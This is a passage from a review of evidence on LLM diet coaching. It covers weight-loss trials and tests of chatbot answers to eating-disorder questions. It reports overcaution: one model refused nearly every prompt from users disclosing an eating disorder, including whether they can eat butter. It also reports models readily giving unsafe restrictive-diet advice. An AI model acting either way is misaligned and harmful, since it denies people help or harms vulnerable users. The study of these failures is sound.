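Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial or a formal reply to it. Reiter (2026) returned to the wider subject in *NLG Evaluation*, a review of how researchers evaluate text-writing systems. Reiter calls randomised trials very rare in that field and writes that medical methods of evaluation sometimes give different results from the field's usual ones. The review's main example is a different trial, on general health questions, in which LLMs did well when researchers gave them the medical scenario directly and much worse when ordinary people had to describe it to them.

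## Other studies that measured people's intentions, behaviour or weight

Li and colleagues' seven-week trial found that LLM features added little or nothing to a diet bot. Some other studies of automated diet advice asked people whether the advice was helpful or whether they meant to act on it, and others measured their weight. The LLM studies that come closest to counselling measured only opinions and intentions, and most of the studies that measured weight tested something other than LLM counselling.

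### Ratings from people trying to lose weight

Huang, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on 87 adults enrolled in a year-long weight-loss trial. They took five weeks from the records of earlier participants, some showing weight loss and some weight gain. For each week, an experienced weight-loss coach and ChatGPT each wrote a message based on the same weight, calorie and exercise data. The participants imagined that the data were their own and rated each message's helpfulness from 1 to 5, without knowing that a model had written half the messages.

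ChatGPT did worse at first. Participants found its messages impersonal and negative, and some messages made wrong assumptions about the person. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to ask for, among other things, "a very encouraging and empathetic message with touches of humor", and had other participants rate the new messages alongside the same human ones.

| Measure | First prompt | Revised prompt |
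|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's messages rated 3 or higher | 66% | 82% |
| The coach's messages rated 3 or higher | 89% | 88% |
| Coach's lead, in standard deviations | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT's messages mistaken for the coach's | 30% | 50% |

The results still favour the coach's messages over the revised ones (p = 0.037), though by much less than before, whereas the paper's abstract describes the two as matching. The p-value is probably too low, because the test treats 200 pairs of ratings from about 40 people as independent, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

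The raters also differed. Judging by the numbers of ratings, they were probably 47 people who were one month into the programme for the first prompt and 40 who had finished the year for the revised one. But both groups rated the coach's messages about equally, so the better prompt is the most likely reason for ChatGPT's improvement.

Under both prompts, participants complained that ChatGPT's messages were formulaic, used too many exclamation marks and focused too much on the numbers. In Li and colleagues' trial, people had complained that the counselling ignored their food diaries. Evidently a model needs people's data to coach them, but it also has to do more than repeat the data back.

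Huang and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with anyone's weight. They note that people typically lose only 1 to 2 percent of their body weight when they receive automated messages without a wider programme, so even well-liked messages may have little effect alone.

### Motivational interviewing by an LLM

A helpful message may do little for someone who hasn't decided to change. Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, built an LLM counsellor for people in that position. CounselLLM runs on Llama 3 8B, the small model that Li and colleagues also used, but it follows a method called motivational interviewing. In this method a counsellor helps clients explore their mixed feelings about a change and find their own reasons for making it. It has four main techniques:

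- open questions, which invite the person to talk, such as how eating better might benefit them;
- affirmations, which recognise a strength or an effort;
- reflections, which the bot in the seven-week trial also used;
- summaries, which draw the main points together.

In one of the paper's examples, a person eats sugary cereal because they seldom prepare meals ahead, and says they lack the time and recipes for anything healthier. The sample reply restates that they want a better breakfast but find preparation hard, and includes encouragement that noticing this is a good first step. It ends with a question about what small step would put healthier food within reach in the morning. The person has to come up with the plan, whereas the bot in the seven-week trial made its own suggestion.

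Bak and colleagues gave the model a counsellor's role, background on diet and counselling, and 20 excerpts from real counselling sessions, without retraining it. The excerpts mattered most. One of the researchers' main aims was for the model to prompt people to compare their eating with the kind of person they wanted to be. It rarely did this with only the role and background, but did it much more often with the excerpts. In replies to 27 written scenarios, the version with all three used open questions, reflections and summaries about as often as two human counsellors did, and affirmations more often.

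Bak and colleagues recruited 26 adults for their experiment with people and describe 24 of them. All had at least two concerns about their diet and meant to improve it within six months, but not within the next 30 days. Each person talked to CounselLLM and to plain Llama 3 for about ten minutes, on different diet topics and in varying order.

Participants' knowledge and their views of the risks, benefits and barriers did not change significantly more with one system than with the other. The knowledge result means little. The researchers measured knowledge by having people talk about the topic for two minutes and counting ideas per word, so someone who listed false ideas could have scored as well as someone who listed true ones.

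Participants rated how likely they were to change their diet immediately, from 0 to 10. Ratings rose after conversations with both CounselLLM and plain Llama 3, but rose significantly more after CounselLLM (p < 0.001 after correcting for the number of tests). In the last third of the conversations, people talking to CounselLLM made 19 statements of commitment and none resisting change, while people talking to plain Llama 3 made 20 statements resisting change.

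This is good evidence that a small LLM can get people to talk about changing, but weaker evidence that they will change, partly because nobody recorded what they ate the following week. The participants shared their screens with the researchers, and Bak and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have been aware of the study's purpose. Someone who has just promised a counsellor to eat less sugar, with a researcher watching, will probably report a strong intention a few minutes later. To qualify for the study, participants also had to intend to eat better but not have started, so a stronger intention may not have been what they needed.

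### A forecast followed by a chat

*Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children* also measured intentions as its main outcome, using the version of Llama 3 that three dietitians had tested. The researchers showed 121 mothers a forecast of their child's risk of becoming overweight, and each mother then had one conversation with the model. The mothers' average ratings on the main questions, including whether they intended to change their family's habits, were above 4.9 out of 5. In their comments, 112 mothers described the changes as feasible if made gradually.

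The study had no comparison group, so the near-maximum ratings could have come from the forecast, the conversation or politeness. The forecast is fairly good for young children and much weaker for teenagers. Given one child who will be overweight at about age three and one who won't, it assigns the higher risk to the right child 87 percent of the time. At age 14 this falls to 69 percent, where guessing would give 50.

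The forecast uses birth weight, early growth, the mother's BMI, and her smoking and drinking, among other things, but not what the family eats. A mother could therefore leave highly motivated to cook differently, but she couldn't learn from the forecast how much difference that would make.

### Photos of meals in a weight-loss group

Weight change is a more direct measure of whether diet advice works than ratings of the advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI shows effectiveness in aiding weight loss* describes a field experiment by the marketing researchers Catherine Tucker and Linyi Li with 416 people in an online weight-loss programme in China. A large company ran the programme, which offered diet and exercise tips and a group chat on the messaging app WeChat. For three weeks in late 2024, some participants could also send photos of their meals to a generative AI tool and get a report with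 advice such as adding vegetables or choosing leaner meat.

The article doesn't name the model. It was very probably an LLM that accepts images, because it turned photos into written advice. It gave feedback on meals but did not hold counselling conversations.

| Group | Access to the AI tool | Average weight loss |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 0.966 kg |
| Private | Through a private chat with an administrator | 1.426 kg |
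| Public | In the group chat, where everyone saw the photo and report | 1.358 kg |

The private group lost 0.46 kg more than the control group. If all of that was fat, at roughly 7,700 calories a kilogram, the groups differed by about 170 calories a day in what they ate or burned. This is close to the 150 calories a day that Li and colleagues' trial could not rule out as a benefit of its LLM features, so the two results may not conflict. Weight also changes with water and salt, particularly in the first weeks of a diet, and three weeks is too short to show whether the difference would last.

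MIT Sloan also reports that the number of people no longer classed as obese rose from six to 17. Because two of the three groups had the tool, the rate may not have nearly tripled. If the groups were of equal size and the 17 came from both AI groups together, the rates would be about 4 percent without the tool and 6 percent with it. People who started just above the obesity threshold could also leave the category by losing very little weight.

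The public group had the highest dropout rate. Tucker suggests that people may have felt pressure when they kept reporting worse results than the group's most active members. Private access increased the number who stayed to the end. If the researchers could weigh only those who stayed, the public group's average may overstate how well the tool worked, since people who lose little weight are probably more likely to quit.

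The tool helped people with less education and less knowledge of nutrition the most. This makes sense, because people who can't tell which part of a meal is fatty can learn that from a report on what they are eating. The result also suggests that information helps some dieters more than one would expect from the HAI-Coaching dataset, in which hardly anyone mentioned a lack of knowledge among their struggles.

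### A chatbot added to a food tracker

Wen, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Health Chatbot and Plate Recognition*, tested an LLM more directly, in 80 overweight adults. Both groups received health education through an app and used image recognition software to estimate what was on their plates. Only the intervention group also had a ChatGPT-powered chatbot, on the messaging app LINE, for weight-loss advice.

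The intervention group's BMI fell by 1.32 points more than the control group's, or about 3.6 kg for someone 1.65 metres tall. The intervention group also gained more in health literacy, walked about 1,900 more steps and ate fewer late-night snacks. Yet the abstract reports that "the AI chatbot alone lacked significant effects on primary outcomes", although the chatbot is the only difference it describes between the groups.

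The researchers also analysed chatbot use separately and found that it didn't predict weight loss, so something else may have produced the gap between the groups. The most obvious candidate is a difference in the participants themselves. They were not assigned to groups at random, so the intervention group may have been keener to lose weight from the start. Wen and colleagues also suggest that people may have changed their behaviour because they knew they were being observed. The study is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot caused weight loss, even though it reports the largest effect on weight of any LLM study here.

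### An automated programme against human coaches

The strongest trial in this area, by Mathioudakis and colleagues, compared AI-run and human-led versions of the Diabetes Prevention Program, an established American course of diet, exercise and coaching for people at risk of type 2 diabetes. The AI it tested was not an LLM. Adults who complete a human-led programme are 58 percent less likely to develop the disease, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025), but busy schedules and a shortage of places keep many people out.

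The researchers randomly assigned 368 adults with prediabetes who were overweight or obese to an AI-led or human-led diabetes prevention programme. According to HealthDay's *AI diabetes prevention program yields similar results as human led program*, the AI version used a phone app and a Bluetooth scale. The app, Sweetch, mainly sent people tailored notifications. The human coaches led their groups remotely. Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026) found no other randomised trial in their review of 11 studies, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*.

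| Outcome | AI-run | Human-led |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Met the combined health goal at 12 months | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5 percent of body weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |

To meet the combined goal, people had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, below 6.5 percent. They also had to lose 5 percent of their weight, lose 4 percent and exercise for 150 minutes a week, or lower their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points. At least 27 of the 58 people in the AI group who met the goal must have done so without losing 5 percent of their weight. Ekwunife and colleagues give 12.6 and 12.4 percent for a "combined" outcome, but that seems to be only one part of the full goal.

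This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. EMJ's *AI Program Matches Human Coaching in Diabetes Prevention* gives the margin as 15 percentage points. That was generous, since the AI programme would have been at the limit if it had succeeded with 17 percent of people, compared with 32 percent for human coaching. The results make a shortfall of more than 8.2 points unlikely.

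The weight result is less certain. The percentages are consistent with 31 of 183 people in the AI group and 37 of 185 in the human-led group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 11 points in favour of the human-led group to 5 points in favour of the AI group. The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either programme helped. Only half of the people referred to the remote human-led groups finished, and if those groups worked poorly, matching them would be a modest achievement.

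Twenty-four more people completed the AI programme than the human-led one, but one fewer met the health goal. This is the most useful finding for judging chatbots, because many studies of diet apps report how often people open the app or how long they keep using it, and those measures may not show whether people's health improves.

### Personalised diets, messages and older chatbots

People often expect AI to help by fitting advice to the individual. One way to do this is to use machine learning to predict how a person's blood sugar will respond to particular foods. According to Zhang and colleagues, Zeevi and colleagues trained such a model on data from 800 people who wore glucose monitors for a week and recorded 46,898 meals. The model predicted responses in 100 new people from information including their blood tests, habits and gut bacteria.

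A personalised diet didn't lead to more weight loss than a standard low-fat diet in a trial by Popp and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues also describe. An algorithm personalised the diet, and 204 adults followed one diet or the other for six months. The personalised group lost 3.26 percent of their weight and the low-fat group 4.31 percent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The algorithm was not an LLM and gave no counselling, but the result is a reason not to assume that more individual advice is better.

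In India, Chadwick and colleagues compared AI-tailored WhatsApp messages with fixed ones among 1,048 adults without diabetes. According to a review by Ekwunife and colleagues, the tailored messages did not improve BMI or physical activity more than the fixed ones. The study did not assign people at random, which weakens the comparison, and the review classes the system as lifestyle coaching software, not as a chatbot.

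A small trial suggests the opposite. Wang, Faruqui and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care*, randomly assigned 19 people with type 2 diabetes to get either a daily text message with food and exercise advice or no message. A neural network, not an LLM, predicted each person's next-day weight and blood sugar, and a second program searched for meals that would improve them. A nurse checked every recommendation before it went out.

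Over three months the message group lost 5.87 lb (2.7 kg) and the other group lost 3.57 lb (1.6 kg). The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and they chose only people with six months of complete diet, weight and activity records, who are presumably much more diligent than the average dieter.

The evidence for chatbots that predate LLMs is even weaker. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* (2026) describes most evaluations as small, short, not randomised or mainly technical. One bot, Paola, used IBM's Watson software to coach 31 adults aged 45 to 75 for 12 weeks. Their activity, diet and body composition showed early signs of improvement, and 90 percent stayed to the end, although about a quarter missed the first weekly check-in they had to do alone.

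The two chatbots that Ekwunife and colleagues included were for teenagers, and both studies only compared people before and after using them. The reviewers did not pool the 11 studies into one average because the designs and outcomes differed too much. Several of the studies came from companies assessing their own products, including one of 3,933 Lark app users whose authors all worked for Lark.

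*The effectiveness and safety of a mobile application-based self-regulation intervention* (Doody and Wren, 2026) reports a 26-week randomised trial in British adults with obesity. People given an app that teaches users to manage their own eating and activity, without a chatbot or coach, lost more weight than people who received only advice to lose weight. To show that conversation adds a benefit, an LLM diet coach would therefore need to outperform a simple app as well as no help.

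### Trials under way

Texas Tech University is sponsoring a trial of whether ChatGPT can do a dietitian's job, according to *Comparison Between the Health Effects of an AI-driven Model*, Tundra Space's copy of the registration (NCT07557979). Researchers plan to randomly assign 21 adults with obesity to ChatGPT Premium, a licensed dietitian, or the same dietitian using ChatGPT, and to compare their weight after eight weeks.

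The registration gives estimated completion dates of 30 September 2026 for the main measurements and 31 December for the whole trial. Its last update, in May, listed the trial as not yet recruiting, and no results appear to have been published.

Even if well run, this trial would be too small to settle much. With seven people in each group, if weight changes vary between people with a standard deviation of 3 kg, the difference between groups would have to be about 5 kg to have an 80 percent chance of reaching significance. In the WeChat programme, the private group's advantage after three weeks was less than half a kilogram.

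The "AI-only" label may also be misleading. Another copy of the record, from Syfrah (2026), describes the group as "human assisted" and mentions clinical judgement. It also lists participants as not knowing which treatment they get, which would make sense only if a person delivers the advice in every group. The trial would then be testing plans that ChatGPT wrote and a professional may have corrected, so its result would be of little use for judging what happens when a person uses ChatGPT alone at home. The trial also excludes people with diabetes, kidney disease and other chronic illnesses, for whom a chatbot's mistakes matter most.

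Two other trials are closer to everyday coaching. University of North Carolina researchers are recruiting about 20 adults aged 18 to 39 for a 12-week smartphone weight-loss programme, with or without a generative AI chatbot, according to FindATrial's *Chatbot-enhanced 12-week smartphone weight-loss program for young adults*. Clinical Trials Finder describes a chatbot that helps people keep food records and overcome obstacles, in optional conversations that expire at midnight.

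Seoul National University Hospital has been recruiting since June 2026 for a trial of "agentic" AI diet management. The trial's main completion date has moved from September 2026 to February 2027, according to DataLookout's *Agentic AI Personalized Dietary Management Study*.

### Which findings carry over to LLM counselling

The two studies of messages and motivational interviewing apply most directly, because people in them judged text written by LLMs. They support using an LLM to draft coaching messages and show that instructions and good examples can greatly change its style. It is still unknown whether people who like those messages eat differently.

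The WeChat result applies to feedback on meals that people photograph, but not to counselling. It may not apply to people using a chatbot alone, because every participant had joined an organised programme and could talk to others in the chat. A home user would need to take the photo, ask for advice and come back the next day without that support.

The diabetes prevention trial shows that people can complete a year of lifestyle coaching without a human coach and do about as well as people who had one. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT matches a human coach, because the trial's app followed an established programme with set goals, regular weighing and notifications, while a general chatbot only responds to questions and may answer the same question differently next time. Researchers could add an LLM counsellor to that kind of programme and test it against the same programme without the LLM, which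 would separate the effect of the conversation from the effects of weighing and reminders.

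## Emotional wellbeing, eating disorders and reported harm

Most trials of diet programmes count weight loss as success, but losing more weight can be dangerous for a person with anorexia nervosa, an illness in which people restrict food and dread gaining weight. A chatbot could give that person a correctly calculated calorie deficit and kind encouragement, and following the advice could make them more ill.

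Other eating disorders include binge-eating disorder and bulimia nervosa, in which people binge and then try to compensate, for example by purging. In the review *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, Linardon (2026) notes that most people with an eating disorder get neither a diagnosis nor treatment. Many of the people at risk therefore couldn't warn a chatbot about their illness.

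Researchers have repeatedly shown that chatbots give unsafe answers to the kinds of questions these people ask. There is much less evidence on how many people have been harmed, because in most studies the researchers asked the questions themselves.

### Why ordinary advice can do harm

*Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people with eating disorders may see restricting food as progress towards a personal goal, not as a symptom. Their questions can therefore sound like any other dieter's. Suppose a student who has eaten almost nothing since morning asks how to stop snacking at night. The usual tips are fine for someone who has had dinner, but they would help her skip what may be her only meal of the day. A dietitian would find this out by asking what she had eaten.

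Calorie targets carry a similar risk, because they give someone who already counts obsessively a number to stay under. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 commentary, warns that feedback based only on calorie counts can reinforce disordered behaviour. An app that praised people for staying below their target would praise this student most on the days she ate least. The bot in the seven-week coaching trial asked about diaries below half the calorie goal, but only to check for logging mistakes, even though such low totals can be accurate.

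Chatbots also tend to agree with people. In Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of the AI safety company mpathic, gives the example of someone who asks for help planning a very low-calorie diet. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) adds that models learn partly from Reddit posts and diet industry advertising, so some of the advice they repeat is bad.

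The seven-week trial found no significant difference in average mood scores between groups, but that result can't rule out this sort of harm, because one person's decline would barely change an average over 28 people.

### Naming the illness is the easy part

Models do well when someone describes a patient and asks what is wrong. Linardon's review covers a 2026 study in which Linardon and Messer gave ChatGPT-5.4 a written case of a restrictive eating disorder, changing only the person's weight. The model identified an eating disorder in 90 to 100 percent of its answers and always recommended specialist treatment. Clinicians had identified an eating disorder in 16 to 47 percent of their responses and recommended specialist treatment in 17 to 35 percent.

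As in an exam question, the case writer had listed the symptoms, and the prompt asked about the problem directly. The student with the evening snack doesn't list her symptoms or ask about the problem directly, so a model could know a great deal about anorexia and still treat her question as one about snacks.

### Tests with invented and borrowed questions

One early audit, CCDH's *AI and Eating Disorders*, reported in 2023 that AI tools generated harmful eating disorder content 41 percent of the time. That figure depends heavily on what the testers asked, so it doesn't show how often ordinary conversations produce such content.

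In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025) invented ten children aged 10 to 15 and ran each child's script once through free versions of ChatGPT and Claude between December 2023 and January 2024. Some were only curious about weight or dieting. Two were underweight, wanted to lose weight quickly and secretly, and distrusted their parents and doctors.

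The chatbots discouraged drastic dieting, and in all 20 conversations they suggested talking to a trusted adult or a professional. But they gave advice without asking for more information. They recommended water to avoid "unnecessary snacking" and listed commercial diets on request, sometimes after the child had given an age. They never pointed to a regulated service such as the NHS, even when a child seemed to be planning to restrict food. Twenty conversations are too few to estimate how often chatbots give such answers, and the models are now very old.

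In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 3,634 posts from Reddit's eating disorder communities, and clinicians read 100 of the answers. Every model produced some harmful content, such as a bias towards weight loss or health advice too general for the person asking. The clinicians reviewed only the AI answers, so their review doesn't show whether the advice Reddit users gave each other was any safer.

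#### What sets off a refusal

Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, wrote 11,712 prompts by combining a statement about the user with a request. The statement was either an ordinary goal, such as wanting to eat well, or a "risky" one, such as disclosing an eating disorder, asking for a friend who has one, or claiming a specialist's approval. The request was also either ordinary or risky, such as a plan with very few calories. They tested three small models that anyone can download, and counted how often each refused outright:

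| Statement | Request | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Risky | 0% | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| Risky | Ordinary | 45.9% | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Risky | Risky | 69.5% | 82.9% | 96.6% |

The models responded mainly to what people said about themselves. When someone asked for a severely restricted diet and gave an ordinary reason, the models nearly always gave some help. Someone who doesn't recognise their eating disorder, or wants to hide it, is most likely to ask this way.

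One of the paper's authors, a clinician who specialises in eating disorders, rated a sample of 268 answers. When an ordinary statement came with a risky request, the clinician judged 15 of 21 answers from each of the three models unsafe. The identical counts suggest that the request mattered more than how a model worded its reply. Even when both the statement and the request were ordinary, the clinician judged about 30 percent of the advice from Gemma and Llama unsafe, and 4 percent of Qwen's.

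Pucci and colleagues report that 44.7 percent of the sampled answers were safe, but that seems to be the share among answers that gave advice. The clinician rated every refusal safe, and the published breakdown implies that more than half of all 268 answers were safe. The sample was also split evenly between the four kinds of prompt, unlike real conversations.

The paper's other measure is "food noise". The term usually means persistent, unwanted thoughts about food, and Pucci and colleagues use it for language that might encourage such thoughts. Nearly all the answers that complied with a request contained this language, but the paper's word lists include common "healthy" foods and cooking methods, so almost any meal suggestion would count. A more useful result is that mentioning calories in the question greatly increased this language in the answer, including talk of numbers and restriction.

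#### Whether refusing is the right answer

In one prompt, a person discloses anorexia and asks whether they can eat butter. Pucci and colleagues treat a direct answer to such a person as potentially unsafe, and Gemma refused nearly every prompt of this type. But a clinician who knew the person might well say yes, and a refusal could confirm their belief that butter is something to fear. The clinicians Pucci and colleagues consulted cautioned that a good reply has to balance safety with empathy.

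Wang and colleagues argue that refusals are a poor response to questions on this subject, because they treat ordinary worries about food as illness and leave people without useful help. In their tests of newer models, only 0.04 percent of answers were refusals, so the quality of the advice was what mattered.

#### Who gets the careful answer

Wang and colleagues tested GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B on 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum. Many questions contained hints that a clinician would notice, such as forum slang for a final target weight. Each model answered every question once with no user profile and 16 times with a short profile attached. The profiles varied the user's race, gender and BMI, and 70 percent mentioned an eating disorder.

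Claude, acting as the judge, rated each answer's risk in seven categories. These came from Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, who had interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates. They include encouraging disordered behaviour, helping to hide symptoms, and promoting a narrow idea of who gets eating disorders. An answer earned 2 points for low risk in a category, 1 for medium and 0 for high, so its safety score was:

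safety score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₇) / 14

An answer that was low-risk in six categories and high-risk in the seventh would score 12/14, or 86 percent. With profiles attached, GLM averaged 82.8 percent, Gemma 79.5 and Qwen 67.7, so even the model with the best average could have given many answers with a serious fault.

High-risk answers were about twice as common when the models were given only the question. Profiles that mentioned an eating disorder raised the safety score by 10 to 14 points. The models could evidently give safer advice, but often did so only when the user stated the problem outright.

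The largest gap between users was by body size. Answers from Gemma and GLM scored about 15 points higher for people with a low BMI than for people with a high BMI, and answers from Qwen scored 25 points higher. An answer loses roughly 15 points when one of the seven categories goes from low risk to high. Women got safer answers than men, and White users got safer answers than Black or Asian users, but those gaps were generally under five points.

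Extra caution with an underweight person who wants to lose more weight is sensible. But people at higher weights can have the same illness, and these questions all came from an eating disorder forum. The worry is that a heavier person who has started starving themselves may get weight-loss tips where a thinner person would get concern.

These scores probably understate the risk somewhat. A clinician rated 90 of the answers and agreed with Claude on 74 percent of the individual ratings. Claude rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18 percent and higher in 7 percent. The check is limited because it relied on only one clinician, who saw the answers without the questions.

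#### Longer conversations

All of these tests except Sheen's used single questions. In mPACT, a set of tests by mpathic, clinicians play patients over many turns, and other clinicians grade the replies. Axios reported that the six major models the company tested mostly handled explicit talk of suicide well, but all did worse on eating disorders, where the warning signs can look like discipline, fitness or healthy eating. Schlosser also said advice tends to get worse as conversations go on.

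The best evidence on widely used commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, comes from mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026). AI labs pay mpathic to improve their models' behaviour in such conversations. The company acknowledges this in the announcement and states that it applies the same standards to everyone. The announcement gives no scores for eating disorders, so the size of the gap is unclear.

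### Patients, a poisoning and a withdrawn chatbot

Stephanie Kile, a dietitian at the US eating disorder programme Equip, told Science News Explores that some of her patients had turned to chatbots for help (*AI may be giving teens bad diet advice*). In a survey that Linardon cites, one in six community participants had used a general-purpose LLM for education or self-help. Clinicians' reports show that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but they can't show how common harm is, because clinicians see the people who became ill and not those who got good advice or were unaffected by it.

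Surveys of young people have found links between generative AI use and poorer wellbeing, but they don't show that AI use is the cause. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, describes a study of Mexican youth in which those who used generative AI more were less satisfied with their bodies. Those young people could equally have turned to chatbots because they were unhappy with their bodies.

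#### The man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known injury from an AI diet conversation. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide that he bought online, and used it for three months. He came to hospital believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and then began to hallucinate. His doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, and he recovered.

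The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the answer might be reasonable for a question that wasn't about food.

Bromide clearly caused the illness, but ChatGPT's part in it rests on the patient's account. No one can tell what he typed, what warnings he saw, or whether he would have found the idea elsewhere. A single case also can't show how often such harm occurs. The case does show how much can depend on one unasked question, as does that of the student and her snack.

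#### Tessa

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran a helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year. In 2023 NEDA closed the helpline and planned to offer a chatbot, Tessa, in its place, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*. The helpline's staff had voted to unionise, but NEDA denied that this was why it closed the service, citing rising call numbers and its reliance on volunteers (Fortune, 2023).

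An activist named Maxwell then posted on social media that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar replies and published screenshots. On 30 May NEDA disabled the chatbot indefinitely, according to Michigan Public (2023).

Tessa is a poor example of the dangers of LLMs, though people often cite it as one. Its developers had described it as rule-based, meaning that it followed scripts they wrote, and had tested it in a randomised trial. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, point out that it also included a "proprietary AI algorithm". Cass, the company that ran Tessa, told NPR that an upgrade had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Nobody has published an analysis separating the scripted replies from those the new feature produced, and Linardon's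 2026 review still calls Tessa rule-based.

Sharp and colleagues also cite an older exchange in which a user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" The researchers take this as a sign that the bot wasn't truly rule-based. That inference seems weak, since a script written for cheerful answers would produce the same mistake.

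Tessa is more useful as evidence about testing, because the randomised trial assessed one version of the chatbot and the public used a later one. The same problem applies to any chatbot whose maker updates the model after a trial.

### Chatbots built to help

General-purpose models can give useful support when the question is clear. Linardon describes a study in which mental health professionals rated ChatGPT-4o's replies to 32 concerns about bulimia. The replies averaged 5.0 out of 5 for information and 4.3 for emotional support, but only 1.9 for practical help such as access to services. The low score for practical help is consistent with Sheen's finding that chatbots didn't direct children to regulated services.

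Hanzawa and colleagues built a specialised system for the narrower task of advising parents whose child has anorexia, following an established form of family therapy. According to Linardon, raters judged all but about 38 of its replies to 477 invented questions appropriate (92 percent).

Only two studies in Linardon's review measured how people's symptoms changed while they used a generative chatbot. The stronger is a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment, in adults with major depression, generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Over eight weeks, weight concerns fell more among people who used Therabot than among people on a waiting list.

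Random assignment makes it likely that access to Therabot caused the difference. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing yet, so the trial can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of expecting help and having something to do about their problem. A comparison with another active treatment would separate these effects. The participants at risk of an eating disorder didn't have an established one, so the result is about prevention and doesn't show that Therabot is safe for someone with anorexia.

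The other study, by Choi and colleagues, gave an LLM chatbot called WellnessBot to 26 adults who did have eating disorders. Their symptoms fell during the study. There was no control group, so the improvement might have happened anyway, particularly if people joined when they were feeling worst.

The participants' accounts are more informative than their scores. Some described validation that ignored their situation, advice to cope through avoidance, and therapeutic suggestions with no evidence behind them. According to Linardon's summary, users could also trust replies containing clinically problematic guidance. People who liked the chatbot therefore could not always tell when it was wrong.

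Small trials can also miss rare harm, just as ten-question studies can miss rare dangerous answers. If a chatbot made one user in 100 seriously worse, a study of 26 people would probably include no such case. Tests with thousands of prompts can find rare bad answers much more easily, but they can't show whether anyone would act on them. The two kinds of study don't conflict, because a chatbot could reduce weight concerns on average and still give a few people advice that harms them.

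### What developers and dietitians have changed or advised

NEDA's withdrawal of Tessa is still the clearest change a provider has made. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, reduce content about extreme beauty ideals on teenagers' linked accounts. These controls could help with some material, but they do little for adults or for questions that sound like ordinary healthy eating. Axios reports that in the same year the US Federal Trade Commission began asking companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI about the safety of children and teenagers who use companion chatbots.

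The British Dietetic Association advises treating AI as a starting point for basic questions. In its article *Can you trust AI for nutrition advice?*, the dietitian Ludlam-Raine (2025) warns against relying on AI where emotional, behavioural or psychological factors are involved, or where a person has a medical condition. She reviewed ChatGPT's and Google's answers to five common questions. When asked for the best diet for weight loss, ChatGPT described several popular diets, including fasting and very low-carbohydrate ones, but included almost nothing about their drawbacks. She thought its answer was too optimistic about restrictive diets, and neither ChatGPT's nor Google's answer covered the emotional side of eating.

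The advice is sound, but it depends on people knowing that they have such a problem. Those who do know can improve their chances of getting a safe answer by saying so, since the models that Wang and colleagues tested gave safer answers to people who mentioned an eating disorder. Those answers could still be unsafe, however, and they were worse at challenging stereotypes about the illness.

Sheen and colleagues suggest that chatbots ask for more context and adjust their replies as they learn more. A chatbot would then direct a child who wanted to lose weight secretly to professional help instead of giving diet and exercise tips. The researchers prefer this to having chatbots refuse all such questions, because refusals might send teenagers to eating disorder forums. This approach would still miss people who play down their symptoms, and the researchers cite a study in which some users said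 they would tell a chatbot less than a human counsellor.

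## Why so few studies measure outcomes

Linardon found only two studies that measured how people's eating disorder symptoms changed while they used a generative chatbot. Reviews of chatbots for weight, diabetes and heart disease show a similar shortage. A good trial takes a year or more and hundreds of people, while a chatbot's answers can be tested in a few weeks without patients. The model may also be out of date before the trial ends, and companies can sell diet advice without running a trial.

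### How few there are

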